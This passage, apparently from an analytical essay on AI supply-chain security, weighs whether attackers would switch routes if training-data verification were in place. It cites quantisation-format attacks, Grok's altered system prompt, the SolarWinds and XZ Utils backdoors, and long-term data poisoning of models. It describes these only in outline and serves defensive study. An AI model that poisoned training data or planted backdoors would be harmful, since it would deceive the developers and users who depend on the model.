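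### Do attackers change route?

If attackers switch to another route whenever a defender blocks one, verifying the training data will achieve less than it appears to. There is little direct evidence that attackers do this.

Researchers who design attacks do adapt. Egashira and colleagues extended an earlier attack on simple quantisation to the more complicated GGUF format, and Chen and colleagues adapted theirs to get past existing defences. But researchers are expected to look for new gaps, so their work shows what is possible rather than what criminals or spies will do. Grok's problems also came through different routes after xAI tightened its reviews, but xAI described the July failure as a faulty update, and there is no sign that one attacker caused them all.

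Software supply chains provide better evidence that real attackers target the steps between reviewed code and the finished product. In 2020, attackers who had broken into the company SolarWinds inserted malicious code while its computers were building an update. The code that SolarWinds' developers could review was clean, and the company signed the infected update and sent it to customers. In 2024, an engineer discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems. The attacker had put an essential part of the backdoor only in the packaged release, not the public source code, where more people might have noticed it.

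Attackers also target AI software. Sharif cites a compromised package with 97 million monthly downloads that in March 2026 intercepted passwords and keys for AI services.

These attackers probably chose steps that few people were watching, but nobody can show that they would have attacked the source code if the later steps had been secure. We can't yet study this with AI models, because no major commercial model has a verifiable link from training data to weights that would force a poisoner to attack a different step.

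The routes also suit different attackers. An insider who can change a system prompt in an afternoon has little reason to spend months poisoning data. But users quickly noticed Grok's new instructions, and xAI could simply remove them, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden for a year may still prefer to poison the data.
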